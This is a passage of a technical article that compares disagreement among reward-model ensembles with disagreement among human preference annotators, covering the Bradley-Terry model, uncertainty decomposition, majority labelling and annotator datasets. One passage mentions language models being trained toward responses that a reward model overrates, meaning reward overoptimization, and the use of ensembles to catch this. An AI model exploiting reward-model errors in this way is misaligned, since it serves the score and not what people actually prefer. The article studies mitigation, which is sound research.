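# Whether disagreement within reward-model ensembles matches disagreement between human annotators

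## Reward models, repeated human labels and sets of admissible values

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on choices that people make between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model to give responses that people are likely to prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often disagree about which response is better, and two reward models trained on the same data can also rank a pair in opposite ways. Researchers can test whether these two kinds of disagreement occur on the same pairs and in the same proportions. The answer matters for a proposal from decision theory to use a group of reward models to represent a range of acceptable human values.

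*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes an example of annotators disagreeing over two summaries of a Reddit post by someone planning a road trip across the United States. One summary asks whether to revisit childhood memories or see new places. The other asks the same thing and adds a question about the best route. Of 22 annotators, 11 chose each summary. On another pair from the same dataset, about a relationship with a married man, all 22 chose the same summary.

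Suppose ten reward models score the road-trip summaries. Five might score the first higher and five the second, much as the annotators did, or all ten might score the first higher. The models might also split on the pair about the married man, which people had no trouble judging.

### From choices to scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the method to deep learning, using simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people two clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. With language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt instead.

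Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The margin is m = r(x, A) − r(x, B), one model's score for A minus its score for B. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the margin fixes the probability of a person preferring A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The margin is the logarithm of the odds. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 0.62 gives about 65% (odds of about 1.86 to 1), and a margin of 2 gives about 88%.

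Training usually starts from a trained language model. Engineers replace its word-predicting output layer with one that outputs a single number, then run the model on both responses in each pair. The standard loss for a comparison, as given in *RewardUQ* (2026), is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's choice. With a margin of 0.62 in favour of A, the loss is 0.43 if the person chose A and 1.05 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset.

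If 100 people judge one pair, 65 choose A, and the model can set the margin for this pair freely, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 0.62. For the road-trip summaries it is lowest at zero, and for the unanimous pair it keeps falling as the margin grows. The size of a single reward model's margins could therefore in principle reflect human disagreement, without an ensemble. Real models can't set each margin as freely, because the same parameters score every pair, and they usually learn from fewer labels per pair.

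Only the difference between a reward model's scores for the same prompt is meaningful here. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. If one model scores the two road-trip summaries at 5.1 and 5.0 and another scores them at 0.1 and 0.0, the models agree completely, even though their raw scores are far apart. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair summing to roughly zero.

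### Several models for one task

A reward-model ensemble is a set of reward models for the same task, called its members. Identical training would produce identical members, so their training must differ in some way.

The simplest way to make ensemble members differ is to change the random seed, which sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training data. Another is to resample the data. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on as many comparisons as the dataset held, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and roughly 37% did not appear. A third way, which saves computation, is to have the members share one large network and differ only in a small output head. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a single linear layer as each member's head. Other work surveyed in *RewardUQ* uses small multi-layer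 networks as heads, or low-rank adapters, which are compact trainable additions to a frozen model.

An ensemble can give each member its own base model, though this takes a lot of compute. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which made 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 largest were about equally accurate, which is the usual test, averaging 71.4% on held-out comparisons of summaries with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 candidate responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a base model were more alike.

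Training can push a language model toward responses that a reward model overrates. People built these ensembles to catch such errors, hoping that different members would overrate different responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests worst-case optimization, which uses the lowest score any member gives a response. Eisenstein's group also tried the mean score minus the standard deviation. Christiano's group used the variance across members to decide which clips people should compare next, and found that this made performance worse on some tasks. All these uses assume that there is one correct reward, and treat the spread of the members' scores as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data.

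None of these constructions assigns a member to a person or a point of view. Resampling comes closest, but only if the dataset stores every annotator's vote as a separate entry. One member might then be trained on 13 votes to 9 for the road-trip pair and another on 8 to 12, while resampling the unanimous pair can never produce a vote for the losing summary. Splits among annotators could therefore lead to splits among members. Resampling a dataset with one entry per pair provides no such mechanism.

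### Why one label per pair is too few

Most datasets have only one label per pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, "for cost reasons". It adds that repeated labels could help find where contractors disagree, and where one model is unlikely to suit them all. In the paper's data, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

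That figure does not show how disagreement is spread across the dataset. Two randomly chosen labellers would agree 73% of the time if every pair of responses divided people about 84 to 16, but also if 46% of the pairs were unanimous and the other 54% split people evenly. An ensemble whose disagreements matched those of people would behave quite differently in the two cases, and only repeated labels on the same pairs can distinguish them.

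Where several labels do exist, developers commonly merge them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe majority voting as standard practice. Votes of three to two and five to nothing then both become "A is better", and training favours a large margin on each. This is arguably worse than having one label from a randomly chosen person. If 65% of people would prefer the more detailed response in each of 100 similar pairs, single random labels will favour that response about 65 times, and a model that generalises across the pairs can still arrive at a margin near 0.62. Majority labels from a large enough panel will favour it nearly 100 times, leaving almost no record of the minority preference.

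Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotators' labels for the two datasets they studied, which had previously appeared only with merged labels. The public version of HelpSteer2, one of the two, had also left out the samples on which annotators disagreed most, which are the pairs that matter for this comparison.

As a result, little suitable data exists. For *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) needed comparisons that each had more than one annotator. They used four public datasets, one of which was annotated by models rather than people. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses four datasets, three of which are the same.

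### Values that leave some pairs unranked

In decision theory, an admissible set is a set of value functions that each give an acceptable ranking of the options. Option A dominates option B when every value function in the set ranks A above B. If the value functions disagree about which of two options is better, neither option dominates and the pair stays unranked.

An example from Zhang and colleagues makes this concrete. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One response runs to 356 words and lists factors to consider, while the other takes 53 words to explain that it depends on the person's taste. Add a third response, invented for the purpose, which talks about watches. Let the admissible set hold two value functions, one that favours thoroughness and one that favours brevity, with these made-up values:

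| Response | Thoroughness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 3 | 1 |
| Short answer | 2 | 3 |
| Answer about watches | 0 | 0 |

The long answer dominates the one about watches, and so does the short answer. Between long and short there is no ranking.

An unranked pair is different from a tie. If the short answer gains half a point in both columns, giving it 2.5 for thoroughness and 3.5 for brevity, it is still unranked against the long answer. If the two had been tied, any improvement would have made the short answer rank higher. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent an unranked pair, because it treats a margin of zero as a tie, which the smallest improvement breaks. Christiano's annotators could report both conditions. When they marked two clips as equally good, the label counted half for each clip, and when they marked the clips as incomparable, the researchers left the comparison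 out of the database.

Economists have worked out when a set of value functions can represent preferences that leave some options unranked. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) consider preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over prizes) without requiring that a person can rank every pair. They show that a set of utility functions represents these preferences if they satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility and the prizes form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets. The set is also unique in a well-defined sense. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) characterises the preferences for which a compact set of utilities preserves strict preference as well as indifference. This is closer to dominance as defined above, which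 requires every value function to rank the options strictly.

These theorems start with a person's incomplete preferences and derive a set of utilities that fits them. Someone who uses an ensemble as an admissible set starts instead with the members, which come from a training procedure, and treats their unanimous rankings as showing what is better. The theorems do not justify using a set obtained this way.

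Incomplete rankings are still attractive for AI. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single objective function, and explores uncertain objectives instead. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes that when a society agrees on only some rankings, those rankings still give AI systems a limited set of instructions, and that a system is socially aligned if its choices respect them.

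Eckersley mentions that an uncertain objective could take the form of partially ordered preferences or a probability distribution over complete rankings. The difference matters for any comparison with human votes because an admissible set, unlike a distribution, has no weights. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, ask what a person does when an interface forces a choice between incomparable options. They suggest she may mix her competing utilities, with a weight w on one and 1 − w on the other, without making w explicit. With the values in the table, and w as the weight on thoroughness, she picks the long answer whenever w exceeds two thirds. If w varies uniformly between 0 and 1 from one occasion to the next, she picks it a third of the time. If w stays near 0.9, she picks it nearly always.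 The two value functions are the same in both cases, so the admissible set allows for split votes but doesn't determine their proportions.

Halpern and colleagues describe the reward functions in their ensembles as spanning plausible interpretations of human judgment. For that description to hold, disagreement between members should bear some relation to disagreement between people, but it is much less clear which relation. One could require members to split on the same pairs as people, or to split in the same proportions. A weaker requirement is that each ranking held by a sizeable group of people appear in at least one member.

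An ensemble can meet one of these demands without meeting another on the same pair. Suppose all ten members score the first road-trip summary 0.05 higher than the second. Each predicts that about 51% of people will prefer the first, very close to the actual vote of eleven to eleven. But the first summary is also simply better by the definition of dominance.

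## What ensemble disagreement measures

Researchers use the phrase "ensemble disagreement" for at least three quantities: the spread of the members' margins, the way their votes divide, and the uncertainty in their average prediction. These can differ sharply on a single pair. Take a pair on which 65% of people prefer response A to response B, and an ensemble of five members:

| Member | Margin for A | Predicted probability that a person prefers A |
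|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 64.6% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 73.1% |

The margins have a standard deviation of 0.32 in the units of the scores. This isn't a proportion, so it can't be compared directly with a human vote of 65 to 35. It can only help to find the pairs on which the ensemble members differ most.

The member vote share is the fraction of members that score A above B. All five margins are positive, so this share is 100%, 35 points above the human vote share.

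The mean predicted probability, averaged over the right-hand column, is 64.3%, less than a percentage point below the human vote share. A common measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is 0.23 here. A single reward model with a margin of 0.59 would give the same figure, so this kind of "disagreement" doesn't require the ensemble members to differ.

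The ensemble therefore matches people closely on its average prediction and misses them badly on its votes. Two more invented ensembles show other combinations:

| Ensemble | Standard deviation of margins | Member vote share | Mean predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members with margins from 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.32 | 100% | 64% |
| Five members with margins of −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.02 | 60% | 50% |
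| Twenty members, thirteen with a margin of 5 and seven with a margin of −5 | 4.9 | 65% | 65% |

The members with margins near zero split their votes even though their predictions are almost identical. Each of the twenty members is nearly certain, and their votes split in the same proportions as people's do.

Spread itself can be measured in more than one way. *RewardUQ* takes the standard deviation of the members' scores for each response, multiplies it by a scaling factor, and draws an interval of that size on either side of the mean score. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. Suppose each of the five members in the main example gives A and B scores that sum to zero. The mean scores are then 0.3 and −0.3, each with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The intervals are separate with a scaling factor of 1, but they just overlap with a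 factor of 2, so the prediction then counts as unconfident even though every member ranks A higher.

### Variance within and between members

The uncertainty in the average prediction has two sources. Suppose someone picks a member at random and then draws a vote for A with the probability which that member predicts. Write p_k for the probability from member k and p̄ for the average over members. The variance of the vote splits into two parts:

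p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p_k(1 − p_k) + mean of (p_k − p̄)²

The average variance within members, the mean of p_k(1 − p_k), equals p̄ minus the mean of p_k². The variance between members, the mean of (p_k − p̄)², equals the mean of p_k² minus p̄². The mean of p_k² cancels when the two are added, leaving the total variance, p̄(1 − p̄).

The five-member ensemble has a total variance of 0.2295, of which 0.2254 is within members and 0.0041 is between them. *RewardUQ* calls the variance within members aleatoric and the variance between members epistemic, so about 98% of this ensemble's uncertainty is aleatoric. The ensemble of twenty near-certain members has almost the same total variance, 0.228, but 0.221 of it is between members, so 97% of its uncertainty counts as epistemic. Both ensembles predict the human vote to within a percentage point.

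There is also a version that uses entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a vote in bits. A 50:50 vote has an entropy of one bit and a certain vote has none. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) sets out both versions, although the entropy version is older. With H for entropy, the split is:

H(p̄) = mean of H(p_k) + mutual information

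The epistemic term is the mutual information. For an ensemble, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) defines it as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It measures how much someone would learn about a vote, on average, from finding out which member produced it. In the five-member example, total uncertainty is 0.940 bits, of which 0.927 is aleatoric and 0.013 epistemic.

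The choice of measure affects which pairs an ensemble appears to disagree on. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) shows that with plenty of data, the mutual information is roughly the variance between members divided by 2p(1 − p). The same variance of 0.0041 would therefore give about two and a half times as much mutual information on a pair with a mean probability of 90% as on one with a mean of 64%. Adding 3 to each of the five margins leaves their standard deviation unchanged but makes the variance between members about 73 times smaller, because it raises all five probabilities above 96%.

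*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) chooses the variance version, partly because mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. It also cites evidence that existing estimators of mutual information do little better than chance when labels are noisy. This is a concern for preference data because people often disagree.

Neither version uses any human votes on the pair being compared. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives both versions from a single formula by changing the loss function. The formula has a third term, the bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the true distribution. If 65% of people prefer A, the bias of the five-member ensemble is about 0.0002 bits. If 90% do, it is 0.34 bits. The epistemic and aleatoric terms are the same in both cases, so telling the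 cases apart requires repeated human labels.

### What more data does to the members

Suppose that each label on the pair comes from a person chosen at random. With enough labels, the average loss for a margin m is

−0.65 ln σ(m) − 0.35 ln(1 − σ(m)),

where σ is the logistic function. The slope of this curve is σ(m) − 0.65, so its only low point is at the familiar margin of 0.62. The random seed makes no difference to where this point lies, and neither does the choice of resample once the dataset is large. Every member approaches the same margin. The variance between members falls to zero, while the variance of people's votes stays at 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23.

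When 65% of annotators prefer one response, the ensemble's mean predicted probability converges on 65% as the data grows, but the share of members voting for that response approaches 100%, because the margin of 0.62 is positive in every member. If annotators split exactly 50:50, the margins shrink toward zero and chance decides the sign of each one, so the members' votes can stay divided however much data there is.

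If each member set its margin from its own n votes, the standard deviation of the margins would be about 1/√(0.2275n). That is 0.32 with 44 votes each, as in the five-member example, and 0.03 with 4,400. Sampling error in estimating one vote share is therefore enough to produce margins as far apart as those in the example, even if the members do not represent different opinions.

Jain and Bates prove more generally that mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. They assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution of labels and that the data can identify that setting. They acknowledge that both assumptions look doubtful for neural networks.

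A dice experiment shows the same pattern on a small scale. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a language model to predict the outcomes of 500 weighted three-sided dice from short descriptions, then updated its predictions with up to ten actual rolls per die. In place of an ensemble, Lail used a probability distribution over the possible biases of each die. With more rolls, the average epistemic term, which measures uncertainty about a die's bias, fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The aleatoric term, which measures the randomness of the rolls themselves, stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

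### Where the convergence argument can fail

The argument holds only if every member has enough capacity to give each kind of pair its own margin, training reaches the lowest loss, and the training data covers the pair or others like it. Members can be equally accurate on held-out comparisons and still choose different responses, as in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. More labels on familiar responses may not resolve their disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

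Even with unlimited capacity, a reward model can't fit human votes that are inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Matching these shares would require a score margin of 0.69 for each of the three preferences, but the margins around a cycle must sum to zero. With equal data on all three pairs, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. Every ensemble member would therefore approach a prediction of 50% on each pair, so the members would agree with each other even though the actual share is two thirds.

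Finally, every member must learn from the same distribution of labels. If 85% of one group and 45% of an equally large group prefer A, the overall share is still 65%. But if a developer trains one member on each group's votes, the two margins approach 1.73 and −0.20 as the data grow, instead of converging. The variance between the members' predicted probabilities approaches 0.04, which is the part of the human variance that lies between the two groups. The usual ways of building an ensemble don't separate annotators like this.

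### Majority labels change the limit

Now suppose that, for each of many similar pairs, a fresh panel of annotators votes and the developer keeps only the majority choice. If 65% of people prefer A on every such pair, larger panels produce more lopsided labels:

| Source of each training label | Share of labels favouring A | Margin that members approach |
|---|---|---|
| One random person | 65.0% | 0.62 |
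| Majority of 3 | 71.8% | 0.94 |
| Majority of 5 | 76.5% | 1.18 |
| Majority of 25 | 94.0% | 2.74 |

Members trained on majority labels still converge on the same predictions, so their votes remain unanimous. But their mean predicted probability now approaches the chance that a panel's majority favours A, rather than the share of people who do. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) likewise concludes from theory that models trained on individual labels should give accurate probabilities, while those trained on majority votes should give less accurate ones as panels grow.

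Training on soft labels, which are the observed shares of human votes, avoids this distortion. The labels average 65% over many pairs, so the limiting margin is again 0.62. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A margin of 0.62 could mean that everyone finds A slightly better and chooses somewhat inconsistently, or that most people strongly prefer A and a sizeable minority strongly prefer B.

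One alternative is to give each response a mean score and a variance that represents disagreement. But pairwise votes alone can't determine both, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted vote shares unchanged, as the same paper shows. The paper therefore adds two coarse labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. It proves that these labels are enough to determine the mean and the variance.

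### Members as people or as estimates

In *Distributed NLI*, Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) suggest an analogy between an ensemble and a human population. They studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People often disagree on these judgments, and the goal was to predict how their answers divide. In the "appealing analogy to collective thinking", sampling a model's parameters is like sampling a person from a large population, and the random starting values and chance events of training correspond to differences in personal experience.

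For the analogy to hold, training randomness would have to produce the opinions that people actually have, in roughly the right proportions. This seems unlikely, because people form different opinions through different experiences, while ensemble members usually learn from the same examples in a different order. The analogy would be stronger if each member learned from the choices of one person, or of a group with similar views.

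The paper's method doesn't depend on the analogy. Zhou and colleagues average the members' probabilities instead of counting each member as one vote, so an ensemble can predict a divided population even when all its members choose the same answer. A proof in their appendix also counts against the analogy. It shows that a model trained on labels from randomly chosen individuals reaches its lowest loss when it predicts the full distribution of human answers. A single model that reached this minimum would represent the whole population, and adding a second would not improve the prediction.

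*RewardUQ* instead assumes that a single, fixed reward function exists and that people's votes vary around it as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Under this assumption, all the variation in labels is noise in the votes. Any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic, and the spread of an ensemble estimates how well the data determine that reward.

This assumption holds whenever one set of scores reproduces the population's vote shares on every pair, even if people's preferences differ. That rules out cycles like the one among A, B and C. If the scores fit, the five-member ensemble represents uncertainty about a single number, the log-odds of the human vote, and its unanimous vote for A is not a defect. To find out how divided people are, a developer would look at the mean predicted probability.

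Calling the members' spread epistemic also implies that more data would reduce it, but Jain and Bates found that much of it may come from the random seed. On three image-classification tasks and one news-classification task, they separated the effect of resampling the data from that of changing the seed. Resampling contributed only about 0.2 to 0.55 times as much mutual information as the seed did. They conclude that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting data. None of their tasks involved preferences, but disagreement among reward models that differ only by seed reflects the same kind of training randomness.

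Lail splits the variance of a rating into three parts: inconsistency within one annotator, differences between annotators, and uncertainty about the group's average rating. Only the third counts as epistemic, since more labels do not make annotators more consistent or more alike. On this account, ensemble members that resembled people would reproduce the differences between annotators, which are aleatoric, but the standard analysis of an ensemble treats every difference between members as epistemic. If each of the twenty near-certain members stands for a person, their divided vote describes the population, but if each is an estimate of the same reward function, at least seven of them are badly wrong.

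### Ten reward models trained on the same data

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much reward models differ when they share a training set. They trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, as a reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, added nine linear output heads alongside the original, and trained all ten heads on the same pairs, so the ten "models" shared one base and differed only in their heads.

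The ten heads gave quite different scores to the same responses. On each of four sets of test prompts, the variance of their scores for the preferred response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. Constant offsets between the heads could have caused this without any real disagreement, but the margins also varied substantially.

This disagreement cannot by itself reflect differences between people, because all ten heads learned from the same labels and none was trained separately on the choices of one person or group. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation to limited data and random optimisation. To make scores reflect a diverse population, they instead asked large language models to imagine people of different ages, cultures and beliefs, and to return a wider range of scores for texts on which such people would disagree.

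Much of the disagreement between these heads was probably left over from their random initialisation. A linear head on a frozen network is a form of logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima, so heads trained to convergence on the same pairs would normally produce the same margins. These heads were trained for only half a pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00001, so they had probably not converged.

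The variance of the margins also doesn't show whether the heads rank the same response higher. If the margins on a pair average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, all ten heads will almost certainly rank the same response higher. If the average is near zero with the same standard deviation, the heads will split between the two responses.

This links training noise indirectly to human disagreement. Suppose each member's margin is the log-odds of the human vote plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.32. On average, a pair that divides people evenly will also divide the members evenly. If 55% of people prefer A, about 74% of members will rank A higher, and if 65% do, about 97% will. The members split mainly on pairs where the human vote is close, although their majorities are larger than the human ones.

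The exaggeration disappears when the error is larger. At a standard deviation of about 1.7, the normal curve that gives the members' expected vote shares nearly matches the logistic curve that gives people's. The expected member vote shares become 55% and 64%, and they also stay close to the human vote share on more lopsided pairs. Such an ensemble would appear to represent the population, even though its members differed only through random error.

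## What disagreement between annotators contains

Annotators' votes contain some random error, so annotators can split even when they hold the same opinion. An even split could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from people who are each nearly indifferent, and we can't distinguish these cases if each person votes only once.

Each person i has a probability q_i of choosing A when asked. As with an ensemble, the variance of a vote is the sum of two parts. The mean of q_i(1 − q_i) measures inconsistency within people, and the variance of q_i measures stable differences between them. If half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B, the variance of 0.25 comes entirely from differences between people, whereas if everyone is indifferent, it comes entirely from inconsistency within them. Ensemble members that represent people should reproduce only the stable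 differences, so if every person chooses A 65% of the time, a unanimous ensemble arguably represents them better than one that splits 65 to 35.

### What the datasets ask

The Reddit comparisons come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Labellers rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Most pairs went to a single labeller, but 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which is probably why some pairs, like the road-trip summaries, were judged by many labellers.

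MultiPref covers general chat prompts. Annotators mark one response as clearly or slightly better, or declare a tie. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four votes on each pair come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had annotators score each response separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Annotators also compared the two responses to each prompt directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) later released their choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had a larger group make the same kind of comparison and added science, programming and 13 languages other than English.

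Most of these papers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They use a version that weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. For a choice between two options that each win half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so the 72% agreement on Reddit summaries corresponds to a kappa of (0.72 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

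| Dataset | Size | Labels per pair | Form of the question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64,832 judgments | Usually 1 | Nine-point confidence scale | 72% between labellers |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Clearly or slightly better, or a tie | Kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs, 10,681 in the first public release | 3 to 5 | Separate ratings from 1 to 5 | Kappa 0.389 for the preferences that unfiltered ratings imply |
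| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 pairs after filtering | 3 to 5, cut to 3 | Six-point choice without a tie | Kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.843 after |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs after filtering | 3 to 5, cut to 3 | Six-point choice without a tie | Kappa 0.890 after filtering |

Agreement depends heavily on which pairs the researchers choose, so we can't use these figures to rank the datasets by how divided people are. In the Reddit project, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two samples from the same model, which were the hardest comparisons, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person, which were the easiest. Gooding and Mansoor likewise argue that agreement largely reflects the gap in quality between two summaries. When the gap is small, a slight difference in taste or a moment's inattention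 is enough to change a vote.

*PersonalLLM* (2024) also supplies varied preferences for many users, but the users are simulated. Each user's score for a response is a weighted sum of scores from existing reward models. An ensemble that reproduced these preferences would therefore match other reward models, which is not evidence that it would match people.

### Reasons for diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different responses, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

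The researchers built a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset. To test whether they would assign the same causes, three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they agreed only moderately. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

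| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

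The columns add up to 161% and 162% because one pair can have several causes. The long answer about necklaces is also a numbered list, so an annotator could object to its length or its format. Some categories overlap by definition. When one response explains acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically and the other rejects the idea, the pair fits both the safety category and the one for compliance versus refusal. With samples this small, the larger percentages could be off by ten points or more.

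Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, but the percentages only partly support this. The coders identified features of a pair of answers that could reasonably divide people, but an annotator choosing between a long answer and a short one may still have chosen carelessly. Without repeat votes from the same people, the coding can't show how many of these preferences were stable.

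Most of the preferences are about things like style and technical depth rather than morality or politics. One prompt asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and people with the same politics could easily prefer different poems. Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ in technical depth, and which is better depends on how much physics the reader knows. Disagreement over whether to refuse a request is closer to moral disagreement, for example when someone asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Refusals matter much more in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a collection about harmful requests, than in HelpSteer2. The amount of moral disagreement a dataset can contain therefore depends largely on its prompts.

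### Values, readings, mistakes and inconsistency

Annotators can disagree because they have different values, including tastes, or because they interpret the prompt differently. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to act as a database server: "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes itself as a server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Two annotators with identical values could disagree about which is better, and one more sentence from the user might resolve their disagreement.

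Annotators also make mistakes. In another example, a response to a question about generators of a multiplicative group recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could easily miss the error. The Reddit researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed details that one of them had overlooked, although it may also have persuaded people to give way.

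Finally, the same person may choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Even where they had first called one response much better, the rate was only 73.9%, and it was 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Some mismatches may be moves to "about the same" rather than reversals, and ten people are a small sample.

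Suppose two different people agree on 60% of pairs and each person agrees with their own earlier choice on 68%. If repeat choices are independent given the person's q_i, each variance is half the corresponding rate of disagreement. The total variance is then 0.20 and the variance within people is 0.16, so four fifths of the apparent disagreement comes from people being inconsistent with themselves. The 68% figure doesn't necessarily carry over to other datasets. On Reddit summaries, different labellers agree 72% of the time, and in this model people can't agree with others more often than with themselves.

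In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some votes express no preference. They looked for people who had scored the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that participants scored from 1 to 100, 136 of 683 such pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this person formed a preference on the spot, sometimes seeing the answer as balanced and sometimes as evasive.

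In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, a reported 36% of comparable pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates inconsistency, because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in meaning and should have received different ratings. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Inconsistent ratings also don't always mean inconsistent choices, since someone who becomes stricter may score both responses lower and still rank them in the same order.

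Removing inconsistent annotators has its own drawback. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half gave prompts harm ratings about 13 points lower out of 100, and excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But the ratings of someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't vary much, so a consistency filter may also select for people with severe views.

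### Which designs can tell them apart

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for separating these sources. Their model of a label combines five things: a meaning of the item that everyone shares, each annotator's own interpretation of it, the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits, and passing influences such as tiredness. How many of these researchers can estimate depends on what they collect:

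| What researchers collect | What they can separate |
|---|---|
| Several anonymous votes per pair | Only the size of the total split |
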